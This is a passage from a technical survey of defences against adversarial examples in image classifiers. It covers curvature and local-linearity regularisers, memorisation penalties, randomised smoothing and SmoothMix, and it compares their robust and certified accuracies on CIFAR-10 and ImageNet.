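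The penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack. The program applies it for only 20 epochs, to a network that has already finished ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0.0% to 36.3% for a ResNet-18 and to 41.4% for a wide network. Standard accuracy fell from about 95% to 81.2% and 83.1%, respectively.

Several checks suggest this robustness is real. For the wide network, increasing the attack to 40 or 100 steps lowered accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that needs no gradients left it at 44.5%.

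The evidence that curvature is a cause is stronger than the earlier evidence for boundary thickness, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly instead of observing it as a side effect. The penalty may also change other things, including the slope. They suggest that adversarial training keeps a small advantage either because it also handles higher-order effects or because they hadn't found the best settings for CURE.

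### Local linearity regularisation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, went further and searched the whole perturbation budget for the point where the loss departs most from a straight line:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\big|.$$

If $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that the search finds, local linearity regularisation (LLR) minimises

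$$\ell(x) + \kappa_1\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x) + \kappa_2\,\big|\delta^{*\top}\nabla\ell(x)\big|.$$

The second term penalises how much the loss bends, and the third penalises its slope. No allowed perturbation $\delta$ can raise the loss by more than $|\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x)$, so penalising both along with the ordinary loss limits what an attacker can achieve.

Qin and colleagues also show that the bend term can be enough by itself. If moving by $\delta$ raises a nearly straight loss, moving by $-\delta$ must lower it by about the same amount, but cross-entropy can't fall below zero. The slope term is therefore at most $\ell(x) + \gamma$. With a loss of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.1$, the loss under attack is at most $0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4$, so the right class still has a probability of at least 67%. In practice, a gradient search may miss the largest bend, so the measured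 $\gamma$ doesn't guarantee that a network is safe.

LLR saves computation because it needs only a short search. Qin and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps in ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With one or two steps, the networks learned a highly non-linear loss surface ($\gamma$ was around 10) and had 0.0% robust accuracy under a strong attack. With four steps, $\gamma$ fell to around 0.1 and robust accuracy rose to 45.9%. Sixteen steps added only 0.2 points. A two-step LLR network, trained with the bend term alone, reached 44.5%. The sharp change between two and four steps makes a three-step baseline, like the one in the label smoothing experiments, hard to interpret.

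They then tested four methods on the same wide CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. All the networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The weak attack was a 20-step version of FGSM. The strong attack maximised the lead of the strongest wrong class, and the strongest attack targeted every wrong class in turn. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Training | Unaltered | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
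|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1 | 56.8 | 54.0 | 48.8 |
| CURE | 84.3 | 48.6 | 47.3 | 45.4 |
| TRADES | 87.4 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| LLR | 86.8 | 54.2 | 53.0 | 51.1 |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weak attack but third under the strongest, where it loses 8.0 points and LLR loses 3.1. The methods ranked in the same order on a deeper network. So a ranking from a weak attack can be wrong even among methods that provide real robustness.

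LLR's lead of 2.3 points over adversarial training is smaller than the gain early stopping can bring, so it depends on how well Qin and colleagues tuned their baselines. Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth activation, made a comparable difference on the deeper network. It raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training from 46.9% to 49.8% under the strongest attack but made TRADES slightly worse.

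The advantage was larger on ImageNet. At 4/255, LLR with two search steps had a robust accuracy of 47.0% and a standard accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training with 30 steps. LLR took 7 hours to train and adversarial training took 36 on the same hardware. The test covered only 1,000 images and left out the strongest attack, which would have had to target each of the 1,000 classes separately. At 16/255 the benefit disappeared, as all methods had a robust accuracy below 8% and LLR's standard accuracy dropped to 51.2%.

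### Penalising memorisation

Other regularisers try to stop a network from memorising its training images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, is a familiar one. Zhang and colleagues compared it with mixup on CIFAR-10 after replacing some of the training labels with random ones, which a network can learn only by memorising. The table gives the test error in per cent at the end of training, with correct test labels:

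| Share of labels replaced | Ordinary | Dropout | Mixup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.6 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 44.6 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| 80% | 73.9 | 35.1 | 30.9 | 24.8 |

Mixup did better than dropout in every case, and the two worked well together. Mixup needed unusually strong blending for this, with $\alpha$ at 8 or 32.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measure memorisation by giving each training image a random label alongside its real one and adding an output layer trained to predict the random label from the network's internal features. On ImageNet, this layer learned about 70% of the random labels, although the rest of the network had trained only on the real ones. Dropout, weight decay, label smoothing and mixup all lowered the layer's accuracy in their experiments, but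 a CIFAR-100 network still memorised a lot with mixup at $\alpha = 10$.

They also turned the measurement into a regulariser. If $\hat p$ is the probability that the extra layer gives to an image's random label, the features train on the additional loss

$$-\kappa\ln(1-\hat p),$$

which grows as the random label becomes easier to predict. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, without which the term would reward memorisation.) The extra layer keeps trying to predict the random labels while the rest of the network learns to make this impossible.

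For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the regulariser raised standard accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. It raised robust accuracy from 16.6% to 18.0% under PGD and from 17.6% to 18.5% under a targeted attack from AutoAttack. The perturbation budget was only 1/255, compared with the usual 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Of the images it classified correctly without an attack, the network still classified about 25% correctly under PGD when trained without the regulariser and 26% when trained with it. This is a small improvement to ordinary training, and these results don't show whether any of it would remain at 4/255.

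Reducing memorisation doesn't always improve accuracy, even on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, the regulariser removed nearly all the measured memorisation but lowered test accuracy. Becker and colleagues suggest that a network trained on few examples of each kind has to memorise individual ones, because the features those examples share may be accidental. This fits the results on ImageNet, where the regulariser improved accuracy only when the network trained on most of the images.

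### The methods side by side

The last column of the table compares each method with other networks in the same study, so it can't be used to rank the methods. None of the studies in this section compares blending with curvature or local linearity regularisation under the same protocol.

| Method | What it restrains | Directions around the image | Extra work per training step | Under iterative white-box attack |
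|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Size of the parameters | None in particular | Almost none | Accuracy falls to about zero |
| Label smoothing | Lead of the right class's score | None in particular | Almost none | No convincing protection |
| Gaussian noise | Average change under noise | All, at random | Almost none | About zero, even with a KL penalty |
| Mixup | Departure from a steady change between two images | Towards other training images | Almost none | Accuracy falls to a few per cent or less |
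| Random-label penalty | Features that identify single images | None in particular | One large output layer | 1.4 points above ordinary training at 1/255 |
| Gradient or Jacobian penalty | Slope at the image | All | Backpropagation through a gradient | Between ordinary and adversarial training |
| CURE | Change in the gradient over a short step | The FGSM direction | Two backward passes | 3 to 4 points below adversarial training on CIFAR-10 |
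| LLR | Largest bend within the budget, and the slope | Worst direction found | A short search, two steps on ImageNet | 2 to 3 points above adversarial training on CIFAR-10 |
| Adversarial training | Loss on the adversarial example | Worst direction found | One pass per attack step, often 7 to 30 | The usual standard for comparison |

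## Can blending help to guarantee robustness?

An attack can give only an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that no change within some distance of an image alters the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with such a proof, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy against any attack within that distance. The blending method SmoothMix produces larger guaranteed distances than training on noisy images does, but a penalty that involves no blending works about as well and takes less computation.

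### Randomised smoothing

Exact proofs about a large network take too much computation. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by certifying a different classifier built from the network. It makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and returns the class that the network predicts most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning class has a probability $p$ above one half, no perturbation of Euclidean (L2) length below

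$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the vote. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 \approx 0.64$.

The proof looks for the network that would lose the most votes when an attacker adds $\delta$ to the image. Among all networks with a share $p$ at the original image, the worst one has a straight decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its share at the perturbed image is

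$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves the winning class with at least 61% of the votes, and one of length 0.64 leaves it with at least half. The proof assumes nothing about the network, whereas the robustness theorem for mixup assumes the network is nearly linear and bounds only the loss.

The guarantee from randomized smoothing depends on the noise, because noisy copies of the original and the perturbed image must overlap in distribution. Mixup inference also averages over random draws, but it blends the input with images from a finite set. The blends of a perturbed image generally differ from those of the original, so the same argument does not give a certified radius.

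The formula treats all the other classes as a single class, so it certifies nothing when $p$ is one half or less. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares it with a version that uses the runner-up's probability, $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$. This version can certify an image even if the winning class gets less than half the votes. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.45$ and $p_2 = 0.2$, the radius is 0.18.

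These radii are small compared with the usual budget. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, so a radius of 0.64 covers a per-pixel budget of only about 2.9/255. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the best noise level for a radius of 0.5 gave 49% certified and 67% standard accuracy. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

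### Why the guarantee is statistical

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the certification program estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and then counts that class's votes on 100,000 fresh copies. It uses the count to calculate a lower bound on $p$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound is above one half, the program uses it to calculate the radius, and otherwise it abstains.

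For $\sigma = 0.5$, the number of copies has this effect:

| Noisy copies | Votes for the winning class | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.775 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

The last row is the largest radius that the program can certify at this noise level, however robust the classifier really is.

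The remaining 0.1% risk comes from sampling and doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. But certification at this level of risk is slow, taking 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used. Predicting an ImageNet class from 100 copies without certifying it took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can also cause frequent abstentions, because a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote close to even.

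### Training the network behind the vote

At a fixed noise level, a larger radius requires more agreement among the noisy copies. The simplest approach is to train on noisy images, which does little against attacks by itself but helps the network classify the copies that smoothing will produce. Three other methods add something to this training:

- SmoothAdv, from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), attacks the smoothed classifier during training and trains on the resulting adversarial examples. It averages predicted probabilities over the noise, because counted votes give no useful gradient.
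- MACER, by Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), estimates the certified radius of each correctly classified image and adds a penalty if it falls short of a target. It therefore maximises a margin directly, without searching for adversarial examples.
- The consistency term of Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, penalises disagreement between the prediction on each noisy copy and the average prediction. It equals a KL divergence plus the entropy of the average, so it also discourages vague predictions.

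Agreement between predictions doesn't by itself make a classifier accurate. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Jeong and Shin found that putting a very large weight on the consistency term often produced classifiers that had the largest certifiable radius on every input but were no more accurate than chance.

### How SmoothMix works

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothMix*, started from the observation that smoothed classifiers are often very confident about the wrong class at points not far from an image. They searched for adversarial examples around CIFAR-10 test images, using a classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$. The average confidences in per cent were:

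| Largest allowed distance | Right class | Strongest wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 66.4 | 24.2 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 59.5 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 82.0 |

At a distance of 5, the classifier was more confident in the wrong class than it had been in the right class on the original images.

This can limit the certified radius because certified regions with different predictions can't overlap. Suppose a point at distance 2 from a photograph belongs to the wrong class with $p = 0.999$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the point's certified radius is 1.55, which leaves at most 0.45 for the photograph. If $p$ were only 0.9, the photograph's radius could be up to 1.36.

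However, the measured averages suggest that this limit is rarely so tight. A confidence of 59.5% corresponds to a radius of only 0.12, which would leave 1.88 for an image at distance 2. SmoothMix may therefore help mainly by moving the boundary outwards along the direction of attack, and the overlap may affect only images with unusually confident neighbours.

For each training image $x$, the method works as follows:

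1. Average the network's predicted probabilities over a few noisy copies to get $\hat F(x)$, an estimate of the smoothed prediction.
2. Take several gradient steps that lower the probability of the right class, averaged over noise. There is no separate perturbation budget, so the final point $\tilde x$ can be far from the image. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, four steps of length 1 allow a distance of up to 4.
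3. Draw a fraction $a$ uniformly between 0 and 1/2, and move that far from the image towards $\tilde x$.
4. Train on noisy copies of this blend, with a label that becomes less confident as $a$ increases.

With $C$ classes, the blend and its label are

$$x_{\text{mix}} = (1-a)\,x + a\,\tilde x, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = (1-a)\,\hat F(x) + \frac{a}{C}\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If the smoothed prediction gives the right class 90%, there are ten classes and $a = 0.4$, the new target for that class is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$. The loss on the blend is added to the ordinary loss on noisy images, with a weight of 5 in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

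The blends stop halfway because the distant point sometimes looks like a real member of another class, and a label that gives every class equal probability would then be wrong. An optional version also replaces the original image with the first step of the search. This makes the classifier more robust at large distances but lowers standard accuracy.

SmoothMix resembles adversarial vertex mixup more than ordinary mixup, because it blends an image with a point derived from that image rather than with a second photograph. Its results are therefore not evidence that blending two photographs increases certified radii.

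### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The next table combines results from Jeong and Shin and from Jeong and colleagues, who used the same kind of network and certification program. It shows certified accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10 for $\sigma = 0.5$. The last column shows the average radius, with misclassified images counted as zero.

| Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Average radius |
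|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise alone | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 3.9 | 0.525 |
| SmoothAdv, fixed settings | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 12.9 | 0.684 |
| SmoothAdv, tuned | 53.1 | 44.9 | 37.2 | 29.1 | 24.0 | 0.717 |
| MACER | 64.2 | 49.9 | 34.8 | 20.2 | 12.6 | 0.691 |
| Consistency, weight 10 | 64.3 | 50.6 | 36.2 | 22.8 | 16.1 | 0.720 |
| Consistency, weight 20 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 37.8 | 27.0 | 21.0 | 0.737 |
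| SmoothMix | 65.0 | 49.2 | 34.5 | 23.5 | 18.1 | 0.715 |
| SmoothMix with one-step examples | 61.8 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 25.7 | 19.8 | 0.737 |

Compared with Gaussian noise alone, SmoothMix with one-step examples raises certified accuracy at radius 1 by 15.2 points but lowers standard accuracy by 3.9 points.

SmoothMix's advantage over the other methods is doubtful. Jeong and colleagues describe its average radius of 0.737 as a significant improvement on the previous best of 0.720, which came from the consistency term with a weight of 10. But Jeong and Shin had already reported 0.737 with a weight of 20. SmoothMix has higher accuracy at small radii and the consistency term has higher accuracy at large ones, so the two seem to trade accuracy against robustness differently. At $\sigma = 1$, SmoothMix reached an average radius of 0.773, below the 0.785 of tuned SmoothAdv and the 0.799 of SmoothAdv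 with the consistency term. The CIFAR-10 results come from single training runs, so small gaps are hard to interpret.

The column for radius 1.75 can be roughly compared with earlier results, because that radius covers every perturbation within 8/255 per pixel. The best method in the table guarantees 24.0% robust accuracy there, apart from the small statistical risk. Good adversarially trained networks classify about half of images correctly under AutoAttack with the 8/255 limit, but that accuracy is not guaranteed.

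On ImageNet, Jeong and colleagues compared four methods at $\sigma = 0.5$, without MACER:

| Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise alone | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0.733 |
| Consistency | 55 | 50 | 44 | 34 | 0.822 |
| SmoothAdv | 54 | 49 | 43 | 37 | 0.825 |
| SmoothMix with one-step examples | 55 | 50 | 43 | 38 | 0.846 |

The test used 500 images, so one percentage point is five images. At $\sigma = 1$, SmoothMix's average radius was only 0.007 higher than SmoothAdv's. At radius 3 both certified 20% of images, compared with 17% for the consistency term and 12% for Gaussian noise.

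It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from blending itself. Jeong and colleagues varied the search, the number of noisy copies and the strength of the extra loss, but didn't test softened labels without blends. On handwritten digits, SmoothMix raised the average radius from 1.620 to 1.789. Limiting the search to a distance of 2 still gave 1.723, so more than half of the gain didn't require very distant examples.

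### The trouble with average radii

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) showed that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. The average also rises far more when a classifier improves on easy images than on hard ones. With $\sigma = 0.5$, raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.38 to an image's radius, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.13.

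Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods consistently made classifiers less robust on hard images while increasing the average radius. Their own strategies, such as discarding hard training images, matched the best published averages on CIFAR-10. The table above has a similar pattern. The two methods with an average of 0.737 certify more images at large radii than Gaussian noise does, but they classify fewer images correctly. Certified accuracy at several radii is therefore more informative than the average.

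### Training cost

These training times for a CIFAR-10 network come from Jeong and Shin and from *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), which used the same model of graphics card. The average radii are for $\sigma = 0.25$:

| Training | Hours | Average radius |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise alone | 4.6 | 0.424 |
| Consistency | 8.7 | 0.552 |
| SmoothMix, two noisy copies | 12.5 | 0.553 |
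| MACER | 14.1 | 0.531 |
| SmoothAdv | 23.1 | 0.544 |
| SmoothMix, four noisy copies | 33.3 | 0.558 |

SmoothMix with two copies takes 44% longer than the consistency term and reaches practically the same average radius. Most of the extra time goes into searching for a distant adversarial example, since the blending itself takes little computation. The 2022 article's own method, which adjusts training to the network's confidence, reached an average radius of 0.562 in 25.3 hours, a larger radius in less time than the four-copy version of SmoothMix.

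### Denoising with diffusion models

*Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) applies SmoothMix's loss to a network with several output branches. Since then, a different approach, denoised smoothing, has become common. It removes the noise from each copy before it reaches an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to the denoiser and the classifier together as one network.

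Diffusion models are well suited to this job because they learn to remove noise step by step. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that denoising starts at the step whose noise level matches $\sigma$. A developer can then use an existing classifier instead of training one on noisy images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its base classifiers this way and describes the results of diffusion denoising with off-the-shelf parts as state of the art.

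According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), randomised smoothing can still certify robustness only against small attacks, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Denoising each noisy copy with a diffusion model also adds computation, especially if it takes many steps.

This standard combination of denoiser and classifier does not use blending. A developer could fine-tune the classifier with SmoothMix's loss, but the older results give little reason to expect it to work better than the consistency term, which takes less computation. Those results also come from networks trained directly on noisy images, so they may not apply to a classifier that receives denoised ones.
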